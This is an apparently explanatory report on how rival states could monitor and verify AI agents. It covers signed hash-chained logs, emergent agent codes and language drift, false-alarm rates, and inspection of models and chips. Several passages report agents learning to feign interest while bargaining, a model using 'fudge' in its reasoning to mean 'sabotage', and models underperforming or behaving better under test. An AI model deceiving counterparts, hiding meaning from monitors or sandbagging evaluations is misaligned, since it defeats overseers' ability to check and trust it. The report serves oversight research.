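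The group scheduled its first meeting for November 30 and December 1 at UNESCO in Paris, hosted by the French Interior Ministry, according to the Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026). The alliance, which supports the group, reported that 42 member states and 400 participants backed it. The ITU does not appear to have published any results from the meeting by December 5. A second meeting is due in Geneva in January 2027.

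The focus group reports to Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the internet's main engineering bodies, lists 25 pieces of work on agents, 17 of them new in June. One is a common data model for linking an agent's identity to its controller and its model. Another covers security when different decentralized identity systems connect, including how to keep revocation consistent across them. Only one of the 25, on security requirements for AI systems in general, had entered the formal approval procedure. The study group's guidelines on agent identity management are due in December 2027. Two governments that want a shared record sooner will have to agree on the format themselves.

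### What each entry should contain

A useful log should show the text of the messages, what the agents did before and after sending them, and whether a person approved. The other side can check some of these fields, but for the rest it has to trust whoever wrote the entry.

| Field | Example from the port's log | Can the shipping company check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | The port's berth agent, acting for the port authority, to the shipping company's agent | Yes, from the signatures and the delegation chain |
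| Time | 09:14:07 UTC | Roughly, against its own clock |
| Message | Berth 4 on Tuesday for $21,000 | Yes, because it received the same text |
| Tools called | Looked up the berth schedule | No |
| Action taken | Reserved berth 4 | Only when the ship arrives |
| Human approval | Duty manager, 09:13:55 | Only that someone used the manager's key |

Human approval is probably the most important field for a state that wants to verify a pledge, but it is weak evidence because a manager who approves 400 deals an hour without reading them leaves the same signatures as one who studies each deal.

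To make tampering evident, the software adds a hash to each entry, computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output. A simpler toy version multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount in the new message in thousands of dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. In symbols, hₙ = (31 × hₙ₋₁ + xₙ) mod 997, and the two sides agree to start from h₀ = 7.

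| Entry | Amount | Hash | Hash if someone later changes the first amount to $16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening offer | $18,000 | 235 | 233 |
| 2. Counteroffer | $21,000 | 327 | 265 |
| 3. Agreed price | $20,000 | 187 | 259 |

The forger changed only the first entry, but all three hashes are different. Anyone who wrote down 187 on the day can tell that the log has changed. With the toy rule, a forger could easily find other amounts that also end in 187. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

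The chain alone doesn't stop the port from changing an entry and recalculating every later hash, because the port controls its own log. The shipping company therefore needs its own copy, or at least the latest hash. Each agent could include that hash in every message it signs, so that a reply also acknowledges everything received so far.

If the two companies' copies match, neither company altered the record alone, though they could have altered it together. If the copies contain different versions of an offer, the signature shows which one the sender signed. If an entry is missing from one copy, a later acknowledgment can prove that the message arrived. This doesn't work for the last message, because nothing follows it. Adding another acknowledgment doesn't help, because it becomes the last message and might be missing too.

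The patrol boats could use the chain without sharing any orders. Each boat would keep its own log and broadcast the latest hash once a minute. The rival could record the 32-byte hash but couldn't learn from it what was in the log. If the navy later released the log, the rival could check that nobody had edited it since the encounter. The navy might still refuse to release it, and the boat's software might have recorded something false.

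### Keeping secrets in a shared log

Neither government needs to read the messages on an ordinary day. A company's software can hash each of the day's messages, then repeatedly combine the hashes in pairs until only one remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. The company sends the final hash to both governments. After an incident, it hands over the disputed messages, along with the intermediate hashes that prove they belong to that day's log. With 20 million messages in the log, each proof needs about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

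Some fields should stay secret even then. The software can store a price or a customer's name as a separate hash, so that investigators see that the field exists but not what it contains. An ordinary hash of a price would give little protection, because an official could hash every amount from $1 to $100,000 and look for a match. The software therefore adds a long random number before hashing, and the company reveals that number only if investigators need the price. Because a company with something to hide would redact as much as it could, the agreement should list fields that nobody may redact, such as the identities, the time and the type of message.

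China's six-month minimum for network logs is too short for this purpose, since cargo owners generally have a year to sue over damaged goods. Two years would be a safer minimum. The companies could keep the logs themselves to avoid creating a central target for spies, and release only the exchange in dispute, perhaps with an hour of traffic before and after it. A company could still destroy its copy after an incident, but the daily hash would prove that the log had existed, and the other company's copy would usually contain the messages.

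### Storing the log and reading it

If agents in the two countries held one million exchanges a day, each with 20 messages of 4 kilobytes, the messages would take up 80 gigabytes a day. A year of messages would take about 29 terabytes, which fits on one of the largest hard drives now on sale. Hashes and signatures would add roughly 2 gigabytes a day.

The logs would be larger if the companies also kept everything their models read. A model typically rereads the whole conversation before it writes the next message, so an exchange of 20 messages involves 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages' worth of text. The total would be 840 gigabytes a day, which a large company could still store easily.

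Reading the log takes the most labor. A 4-kilobyte message contains about 700 words of English, so the agents would produce 14 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 117,000 people working every day.

Sampling would need far fewer people. Twelve readers could cover 100 exchanges a day, chosen at random. If 100 of the day's million exchanges involved collusion, the readers would have about a 1 percent chance of picking one of them. If the collusion continued at the same rate, they would have even odds of finding a case within about ten weeks. That might be soon enough to stop price-fixing, but not an escalation between cyber agents. Software would have to do most of the reading and work out what the agents meant.

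### False names, missing entries and covert agents

Someone who steals a signing key can produce valid signatures. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, contained software signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. A monitor who relied on the signatures would have wrongly blamed those companies. Intruders can also get false credentials from the organization that issues them, as they did in 2011 when they obtained certificates for Google's websites from DigiNotar, a Dutch company. Someone used those certificates to spy on people in Iran. Major browsers have since begun requiring certificates to appear in public logs, where a website's owner can spot one it never requested. Two states could publish their registries of commercial agents in the same way, so that the port would notice a new agent registered in its name.

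It is easier to block an unregistered agent than to identify it. A gateway on an agreed channel can reject any message without a valid signature, just as Google's gateway already blocks agents that a customer hasn't registered. But the agent's owner can then try another channel, such as an ordinary email account, where the agent might pass for a person.

Numbered entries and the hash chain reveal a gap in one company's log, but they don't help if both companies leave out the same conversation. A carrier's records might help. If they show a burst of traffic between the two agents at 09:30 and neither log has an entry for that time, investigators can ask the companies what it was, though the companies could still say it was a software update.

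States are the hardest case, because a state can give a covert agent a genuine registration under a false name, much as it gives a spy a real passport with an invented identity. The agent's credentials would pass every technical check. Registration might still make this riskier. If investigators later linked a registered freight agent to an intelligence service, its government would be caught breaking a specific promise, whereas the other side expects some ordinary spying. A government that cared about the trade might therefore keep its spies off the registered channels. Cyber agents that break into networks would remain outside the system.

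Navies have a further reason to avoid labels. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that China now requires humanoid robots to have a 29-digit identity code that gives the country, manufacturer, model and serial number. Serial numbers in a similar code for patrol boats could reveal the size of a fleet. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a rival saw five boats, and the highest serial number was 60, the same method would give an estimate of about 71 boats in the fleet. Random numbers would solve that problem. A navy might still refuse any permanent number, because a rival could use it to track a boat between encounters and learn how often it went out.

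## Understanding messages when agents develop their own codes

A complete, signed log helps only if someone can understand it. The shipping company's agent and the port's agent have so far bargained in plain English. But agents can also develop their own code through training or interaction, without anyone designing it, which researchers call emergent communication. This can happen when training rewards agents for succeeding together and nothing requires their messages to stay readable. How hard the code is to monitor depends largely on what the monitor has recorded besides the messages.

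### The signaling game

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis reduced the problem to a game for two players. The sender knows which of several situations holds and picks a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the situation, then acts. Each situation has one correct action, and both players want the receiver to take it. The signals mean nothing at the start, so the players succeed only if they settle on the same rule for what each signal means.

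Ships have a rule like this in the international collision regulations. A powered vessel gives one short blast on its whistle when it turns to starboard (right), two when it turns to port (left), and three when its engines are running astern (in reverse). Nothing about a single blast suggests starboard. The three signals could be matched to the three maneuvers in six ways, and each would prevent collisions equally well if every ship used it.

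| Code | One blast | Two blasts | Three blasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual rule) | Starboard | Port | Astern |
| 2 | Starboard | Astern | Port |
| 3 | Port | Starboard | Astern |
| 4 | Port | Astern | Starboard |
| 5 | Astern | Starboard | Port |
| 6 | Astern | Port | Starboard |

With ten situations and ten signals, the number of equally good codes is 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800.

Suppose a navy has trained two patrol boats together and they have settled on one of the six codes. A monitor with a microphone records two blasts, one blast and two blasts. Under code 1, the boat turned to port, to starboard and to port again. Under code 6, it turned to port, went astern and turned to port. The recording fits all six codes, and a longer one would too, because swapping the meanings leaves the sounds unchanged. Knowing how often each maneuver happens would help. If boats hardly ever go astern,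 the rarest signal probably means astern. But turns to starboard and to port are about equally common, so the monitor still couldn't tell which of the other two signals means which turn.

A radar track can quickly identify the code. If the boat turns to starboard after one blast, only codes 1 and 2 are left, and seeing what the boat does after either of the other signals shows which it is. With ten equally common situations, a monitor would need to see nine of the ten signals together with what the boat did, which takes about 19 recorded exchanges on average. Even millions of messages can't identify the code without a record of the agents' actions, which is a good reason for a shared log to include both.

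Real codes are messier than the calculation, which assumes that the monitor can list the situations and that the agents always use the same signal for each. In David Lewis's game, the players can also get stuck using one signal for two situations, or the sender can keep giving the same signal whatever happens while the receiver ignores it. Agents may also sort things into categories that people have no words for.

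### Early experiments with learned codes

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to have neural networks learn such codes from scratch. One of their tasks came from a riddle in which a warden brings one randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch, and can also announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is correct and are all condemned if it is wrong. They have no other way to communicate, so each visit passes on a single bit.

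With three prisoners, the networks learned the best possible strategy within 5,000 games. The researchers then worked out the code from 1,000 sampled games. After the second day, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. The researchers could work this out because they knew who had visited as well as how the switch was set. A monitor with both a radar track and a microphone would have similar information.

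The task was much harder with four prisoners. Networks that learned separately by trial and error did no better than networks with no switch. The most successful method gave every prisoner a copy of the same network and, during training, passed corrections back through the switch from the prisoner who read it to the one who had set it. Rival states are unlikely to train their agents that way.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) started from English instead. For *Deal or No Deal?*, they collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. The items were worth different amounts to each person, and neither could see the other's values. The team trained a network to imitate these conversations, then had it practice against a copy of itself with points as the reward. When both copies learned from the practice, their language drifted away from English,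 so the team froze one copy and had the other continue imitating the human conversations as well as practicing.

The strongest version beat the imitation-only network by an average of 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it won by only 4.6 to 4.2, partly because 43 percent of those negotiations ended without a deal, with no points for either side. The agents had also learned, without being taught, to feign interest in an item worthless to them and later concede it.

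Facebook's researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they changed the training when the agents' language drifted away from normal English. Their paper, published in June 2017, described the drift as an ordinary training problem that they had already fixed. In late July, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down the agents in alarm because they had invented a secret language. The exchanges that the newspapers quoted consisted of English words repeated over and over.

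SIPRI's essay on interacting agents also mentions reports that two AI systems developed a language people mostly couldn't understand, but it doesn't name the case. The worry is reasonable, but the Facebook experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that English can drift when two agents learn from each other and are rewarded only for their score. The agents also learned to deceive in readable English, which should concern monitors more, though the press largely overlooked it.

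Around the same time, several groups reported that agents were inventing codes that resembled human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied when this happens. One agent saw an object, such as a green dotted square, and the other could ask two questions to learn two of its three attributes. The researchers trained the agents on 80 percent of the 64 possible objects and tested them on the rest.

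| Signals available | What the agents did | New objects identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 64 for questions, 64 for answers | The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of signals that stood for the whole object | 25.6% |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | The second answer had no meaning without the first | 38.5% |
| 3 for questions, 4 for answers, and the answering agent forgot the first round | Each answer had a fixed meaning for each question | 74.4% |

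In all three setups the agents got every training object right, so their accuracy was no guide to whether a person could read the code. Only the last setup, where the channel allowed few other codes, produced one that a person could read. In that code, X asked for the color, and 1 in reply meant blue.

The designers of an agent protocol could limit messages in the same way, for instance by allowing only a few message types and some numbers in a berth negotiation. They would give up much of the flexibility that makes language agents useful, because a port's agent that could send only offers and refusals couldn't explain that a crane had broken. But ordinary English leaves far more room for private meanings than 64 signals do.

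### Translating a code and testing its effect

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) treated the messages of trained agents as a foreign language. They had no bilingual texts to learn from, so they matched the agents' messages to human messages sent in similar situations. By their definition, two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation.

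Suppose a car sends message M 80 percent of the time when it is at a junction and 10 percent of the time when it is elsewhere. If both situations are equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that a listener who receives M should believe the car is at the junction with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 percent. If human drivers say "crossing now" 70 percent of the time at a junction and 10 percent elsewhere, the same calculation gives about 88 percent for that phrase, so it is a good translation of M. The method compares such beliefs across many situations and picks the phrase with the smallest average difference.

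The researchers tried this on a game in which two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. They recorded nearly 400 games between people for comparison. They then gave a simulated human listener a translated message and two possible situations, and had it guess which one the sender had been in. The listener was right 57 percent of the time, against 50 percent with random translations and 77 percent with messages that people had written. The method did better in simpler games about colors and pictures of birds, but the driving game is the closest to the patrol boats' encounter. Today's models might find better matches, but they would still need records of the situations.

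Andreas and colleagues also point out that a translation can lead the listener to the right action but the wrong belief. A translator relaying messages between the port and the shipping company might render a code word for "crane broken" as "berth taken", because either message makes the shipping agent look for another berth. The negotiation would go smoothly, but the record of it would be false. The researchers chose translations that preserve beliefs, and a monitor should do the same.

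The researchers could calculate how often their agent sent each message because they had access to the agent. A monitor that can't examine the rival's agent has to estimate those frequencies from logs, which takes more data and works badly for rare events such as a crisis.

A correct translation does not show whether the message had any effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which an agent's behavior changes in response to another agent's messages.

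In one study, researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent sent a message before acting and the payoffs changed every round. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training, replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The link between an agent's messages and its own actions stayed about as strong (0.198 with scrambling and 0.202 without, in the smallest games), even though the agents could not have been using the messages they received. When the researchers altered messages to trained agents, the receiver's choice hardly changed in 89 percent of the smallest games and 99.9 percent of the largest.

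Each agent's messages ended up related to its actions by accident, because the agent used the same part of its network to choose both. When the researchers gave the agents separate networks for messages and actions, the link almost disappeared.

A monitor of two cyber agents could make the same mistake. If one agent's messages grow more threatening shortly before it attacks, that shows positive signaling. It doesn't show that the threats caused the other agent to strike back, since that agent may have responded to the attack alone. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes more generally that a receiver may ignore a message however informative it is.

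*Emergent Language* (2024), a later survey, also counts considering a message and then rejecting it as positive listening. By that standard, a shipping agent that reads a planted instruction and refuses to obey it has listened. Lowe and colleagues' definition is more helpful for an inquiry into who caused an incident, because it requires a change in behavior.

To show such a change, someone has to alter a message and watch what happens. A monitor can hardly do this to live offers between a shipping company and a port. If the agent's owner supplied a copy of it, investigators could replay the exchange afterwards with one message changed. They would need to repeat the replay many times, because models can respond differently to the same input.

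### Whether language models drift from ordinary language

Agents that run on language models start out fluent in human languages, but further training could make them drift away from those languages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) compares two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy written examples, including the reasoning in them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models, rewards a model for reaching the right answer. The reward doesn't depend on how the model words its reasoning, so the wording can turn into shorthand or something even harder to understand.

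Researchers trained three small models on grade-school math problems, five times each with supervised training and five times each with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Other models then read part of the written reasoning, without seeing the problem, and guessed which answer it would lead to. For the Llama and Gemma models, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training. For the Qwen model, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve about 61 percent of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to find new ways of solving them.

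Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning to solve new kinds of problems. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from three small models and one set of problems, and Qwen is the only example on its side of the comparison.

They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off between readability and capability than it sounds, because the theorem's measure of drift grows whenever a model stops producing some of the things people might write. A model that always gave the same correct answer in perfect English would count as having drifted infinitely far. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, is better evidence. Sullivan and Koller note that a penalty for mixing languages made the model easier to read but worse at its tasks.

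Signs of drift in widely used models range from irritating to unreadable. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They also reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions" and makes no sense to a person. Such passages may still help the models reason. According to their summary of a study by Jose, reasoning models performed considerably worse when the illegible parts were removed. Zhu and colleagues used instructions alone, without training, to get models to compress text into a form that other models could read but people couldn't.

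An ordinary word used with a private meaning may be harder to notice than gibberish. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage", which a monitor searching for "sabotage" would have missed.

Most of this evidence concerns what a model writes for itself. Messages to another agent should drift more slowly, because the port won't accept an offer that its agent can't understand. The Facebook experiment suggests that this constraint fails when both agents learn together. The risk is probably greatest in teams of agents that one company or navy trains jointly and rewards for results but not for clarity.

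Meanings might also shift within a single conversation. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that agents that start with a shared understanding can drift apart over many turns. This hardly matters for a berth deal that takes a minute, but it could matter a great deal when two ministries' agents negotiate a text over several weeks.

### Exchanging internal numbers instead of text

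Agents don't have to communicate in words. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, works on those, and converts the result back into text. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* describes that last step as a basic weakness, because text can't carry all the information in the numbers. In an early design, from *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), agents sent each other numbers instead of words. Each agent received the sum of what the others sent, and learned during training what to send.

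Cache-to-Cache, which researchers introduced in 2025, does something similar with modern language models. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. A small neural network converts this cache into a form that another model can use, so the second model can draw on what the first has read without a written summary. In the researchers' tests, this was faster and more accurate than exchanging text.

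A log of such an exchange would contain only numbers. Investigators could try to match the numbers to situations, as Andreas and colleagues did, or have the receiving model describe what it received, though the description might be incomplete. The log would also be very large. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, stores about 131 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a 700-word message would take up more than 100 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text. A carrier that sees only packet sizes might notice the difference, unless the agents compressed the cache or sent only a small part of it.

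Rivals are unlikely to exchange caches, because someone would have to train the connecting network on both models, and both owners would have to expose their models' internals. Agents within one organization are more likely to share caches. The agent that plans berths at the port might pass its cache to the agent that negotiates, which would then write to the shipping company in plain English. Monitors could read the messages between the two countries but not the reasons behind an offer.

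### Whether rivals' agents would share a code

If two agents learned their codes separately, the codes would rarely match by luck. The chance is 1 in 6 with three signals and 1 in 3,628,800 with ten. In experiments, Foerster and colleagues found that separate networks had difficulty learning a common code even when they trained together and shared a goal. Sullivan and Koller had models read the reasoning of other runs that started from the same model and used the same problems. For both Llama and Gemma, the runs were worse at reading each other after RLVR than after supervised training, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

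Two navies that trained their patrol boats in separate simulators should expect one side's learned signals to be meaningless or misleading to the other. Even a single pair of agents can lack a common language. According to *Emergent Language*, agents that use a word differently when sending and receiving have separate codes that work only in particular combinations.

Rivals' agents could still develop a shared code by interacting. Both sides might keep training on their joint conversations, as the two Facebook copies did. A model can also pick up a convention during a conversation without any new training. SIPRI cites an experiment in which populations of language models developed social conventions without central coordination.

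Agents might also arrive at the same code by making the same guesses. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York without arranging it in advance, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. Models that have learned from much of the same internet text may similarly choose the same abbreviation. This is more likely if both sides build their agents on the same open-weight model.

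A common protocol settles formats and labels in advance, as the collision regulations do for ships' whistle signals, but it leaves open what the words inside a message mean. Schoenegger and colleagues imagine one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If one agent takes this to mean any concern and the other takes it to mean only severe ones, both will believe they are following the same policy until something goes wrong.

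One paper proposes testing terms in advance. Two agents look at the same recorded events and judge whether a term applies to each, and a public log keeps their answers. The term enters the shared vocabulary only if the agents rarely contradict each other. By the paper's formula, both agents must judge at least 52 events without contradicting each other to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their disagreement rate is below 5 percent. For a limit of 1 percent, they must judge at least 268.

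The researchers tried this on two versions of a small Qwen model that they had trained differently to moderate content. Only two of the six terms passed, "benign" and "sensitive". When the agents used only those two, they disagreed in 2.6 percent of cases instead of 5.3 percent, though the test had just 50 cases. The terms that failed included "harmful" and "escalate", which two governments would especially want to agree on in a crisis. A term can fail because the agents rarely use it, so this doesn't prove that they understood those words differently.

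Testing would have to continue after the agents were in use. In a simulation, one agent's use of a term shifted after the term had passed the test. Disagreement on the approved vocabulary then rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percent, until the researchers tested again and removed the term. The method also certifies words one at a time, so two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but differ on "high-risk". Its biggest weakness for use between rivals is that it assumes agents answer honestly, and a state could train its agent to pass the test.

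The patrol boats are an easier case, because they need only a few signals and radar can confirm an announced turn. The shipping company and the port could agree on definitions of a berth, a day and a price, but a phrase like "as soon as possible" would be much harder to define.

### What messages reveal about private information

Even when a monitor understands every word, messages are an unreliable guide to what the agents know and intend. For example, agents trained by Lewis and colleagues feigned interest in a hat. A monitor that took their words at face value would have misjudged their priorities, and it would have needed their private scores to detect the bluff.

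Knowing what each side wants can be more useful than reading its messages. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's next move in their games. The predictions were almost as accurate without the agent's message, because the payoffs already contained most of the useful information. Negotiations between real companies are far more complicated, but a monitor that knew the port had six empty berths on Tuesday might predict the port's next offer better than one that had read all its messages.

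*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows through theory and tests that a monitor that reads only messages can miss some hidden exchanges because it lacks the private facts behind the messages. A fixed message format limits how much hidden information can get through.

The same gap makes ordinary messages hard to judge. If the shipping agent offers $18,000, a monitor would need to know the company's highest price to tell whether the offer reveals it. The model clause would let the company keep that price secret, so a monitor could report that it had found no leak but couldn't rule one out.

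### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the software that reads the logs screens 10 million messages a day, 10 of them harmful. It detects 90 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,990,000 |

The software correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless messages, yet only 9 of its roughly 10,000 daily alarms are real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 104 people working eight hours a day. They would almost never find a real one, and people in that position tend to stop looking carefully.

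Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection, which could add at most one real alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in a million.

If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones. But two models trained on similar text are likely to misjudge the same sentences, so the second check would probably remove far fewer false alarms.

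Judging whole conversations can also help. Suppose the 10 million messages form 500,000 conversations of 20 messages each, and the monitor acts only when the software flags at least three messages in one conversation. If false alarms occurred at random, an ordinary conversation would reach that threshold about once in a million times, or roughly one false alarm every two days. If the ten harmful messages were split evenly between two conversations, the monitor would have a 99 percent chance of catching each one.

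In practice, false alarms cluster. For example, a legal negotiation over a cargo of explosives could set off the software with every message. The threshold would also miss an attack that needed only one message, such as a planted instruction to send the cargo lists.

Drift makes these errors harder to control. If the software flags unfamiliar wording, it will flag a lot of harmless shorthand, such as "owner-gated", but training it to accept shorthand will make it more likely to miss a code. The software's error rates could also change whenever a company updates its agent, so a monitor would have to keep measuring them against messages that people have already checked.

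## Inspecting the agents and the computers that run them

If the messages don't reveal whether the port's agent is colluding with another port, a monitor could ask to examine the agent, its stored conversations or the computers it runs on. Three long reports examine how rival states might inspect each other's AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, estimates how soon each method could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods into six layers, so that one might catch a violation that another missed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), led from Oxford, also considers how much inspection governments would tolerate.

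All three mainly address the training of powerful models and their large-scale use. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and a berth negotiation needs far less computation. If the port's agent runs for fifty seconds on an eight-chip server in a data center with 10,000 chips, it uses about one part in 65 million of the data center's monthly computing capacity. The actual share would be even smaller, because one server handles many users at once.

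The table lists the main methods, with readiness as the reports judged it in 2024 and 2025.

| Method | What it measures | Readiness | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Its answers to chosen questions | Simple tests are possible now; reliable ones need much more research | The model, or a supervised session with it |
| Matching fingerprints | Whether the tested model and the deployed one are identical | One to four years from 2024 | Secure chips that sign what they run |
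| Security features in AI chips | The code, model and data that each chip used | Present on some chips, but probably too weak to stop a state | Control of the chips' basic software, and details of their design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Needs new devices and new methods of analysis | The cables, and any encryption keys |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signs of activity | Unsolved technical problems | The servers and their power supply |
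| Re-running a sample | Whether a stored answer came from the declared model | Partly tested; needs computers that both sides trust | The model and the stored session |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Less than a year | Private meetings with staff |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts pick up | In use now | Nobody's permission |

### Testing the agent and matching it to the declared one

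Inspectors could give the port's agent a few hundred invented negotiations, including some in which another port suggests fixing fees, and count how often it agrees. They would have to repeat each negotiation because models' answers vary. The agent might also behave better in the test than at work. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer may deliberately make a model underperform, or the model may do so itself. They add that the tests of 2024 could not measure what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do. That is a serious gap here, because almost any capable model can fix prices and the inspectors want to know whether this one will.

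Testing one agent alone also misses harm that arises only when two agents interact. To find it, inspectors would have to run copies of the port's agent and the shipping company's agent against each other many times, in a place where neither owner could steal the other's copy.

Inspectors learn little from testing a model if the port then runs a different one. Scher and Thiergart describe checking this with hashes, the short fingerprints that also protect a log. During the test, a secure chip computes a hash of the model and the code that runs it, and signs the result. A chip in the port's data center later does the same. If the two hashes match, the port is running the model that the inspectors tested. Companies often change a model between an outside test and its release, so the hashes would often differ for innocent reasons. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of changes,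 which could show that the new model differs only slightly from the tested one.

An agent needs a broader fingerprint than a model does. The same model might bargain honestly under one set of instructions and fix prices under another, so the declared version has to include the instructions, the tools the agent may use and the software that connects them. Harack and colleagues propose a similar declaration for large deployments, naming the model, the hardware and the permitted uses. The port changes its agent's instructions whenever its prices change. To avoid making a new declaration each time, it could hash its standing rules separately from its daily price list and declare only the rules. The model clause lets each state keep an agent's private instructions secret, and a hash is compatible with this because it reveals only whether the instructions have changed. Inspectors would still need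 to see the rules once, or have trusted software read them, to know that they were acceptable to begin with.

All of this depends on secure chips. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data from the computer's owner while a program runs and produces a signed statement of which program it was. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a government that controls the building where the chips are housed. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology and related features. A state could replace insecure chips, but it might have to replace millions.

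### Sensors in the data center

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Baker and colleagues would attach taps to the connections between servers, or even between individual chips, to check that a data center is running what its owner declared. A connection between servers carries around 100 gigabytes a second, which fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would keep only random samples. Analysts would have to work out from those samples which program the chips had been running, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Taps on individual chips would reveal more, but engineers would first have to redesign some of the data center's most advanced hardware.

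Conversations are much easier to record. The million exchanges a day in the earlier storage estimate came to 80 gigabytes, or less than one megabyte a second. They pass through the data center's ordinary internet connection, where a tap could store them all. To read them, the inspectors would need the port's encryption keys, which the port would probably refuse to share. Without the keys, the tap could still count the port's conversations with foreign agents and record when each took place. A carrier can do this too, but the Americans have little reason to trust a count from a Chinese state-owned carrier. They would have more reason to trust a device that both governments had examined.

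Each side would suspect the other of hiding something in the device. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, published design, with no connection to the internet and a case that would reveal tampering. Each government could take apart a few devices at random to check that they contained nothing outside the published design.

Analog sensors are nearly useless for monitoring conversations. Baker and colleagues would use them to estimate a data center's total computing from its power use, then ask the owner to account for all of it. In the data center with 10,000 chips, an error of 1 percent would hide about 650,000 berth negotiations a month. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about another physical control, a cap on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. It would stop the group from joining a large training run but still let it answer users in text. Agents also negotiate in text,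 so the cap would let through the traffic that the monitor is meant to check.

Methods that rely on people also work less well at this scale. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any of them might have reported a violation, whereas a port's berth agent might have a team of five. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be unreliable for small deployments, though they are cheap and need no new technology. To protect informants, the port could send every relevant employee to the inspectors' office from time to time, for visits of equal length, so that managers couldn't tell who had reported a violation.

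### Sampling stored sessions

A session is one complete conversation, including the agent's messages, tool use and private steps. Inspectors can't read every session, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If 1 percent of sessions break the rules, a random session has a 0.99 chance of being clean. The chance that 300 are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so inspectors who read 300 sessions have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. A sample of 300 works about as well for a port with 100 million sessions as for one with 100,000, and the twelve readers in the earlier estimate could finish it in three days.

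Rarer violations need larger samples. If one session in a thousand contains a violation, the inspectors would need to read about 3,000 sessions for the same assurance, and if one in ten thousand does, about 30,000. They also have to recognize a violation when they read it. If one session in a hundred contains a violation and the inspectors notice only half of those they read, their chance of catching at least one in a sample of 300 sessions falls to 78 percent.

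Harack and colleagues would have the operator commit to its records before the inspectors choose which ones to examine. The port would hand over its daily hash before the inspectors drew their numbers, so it would be too late to rewrite a session they selected. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the sessions would add around 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model.

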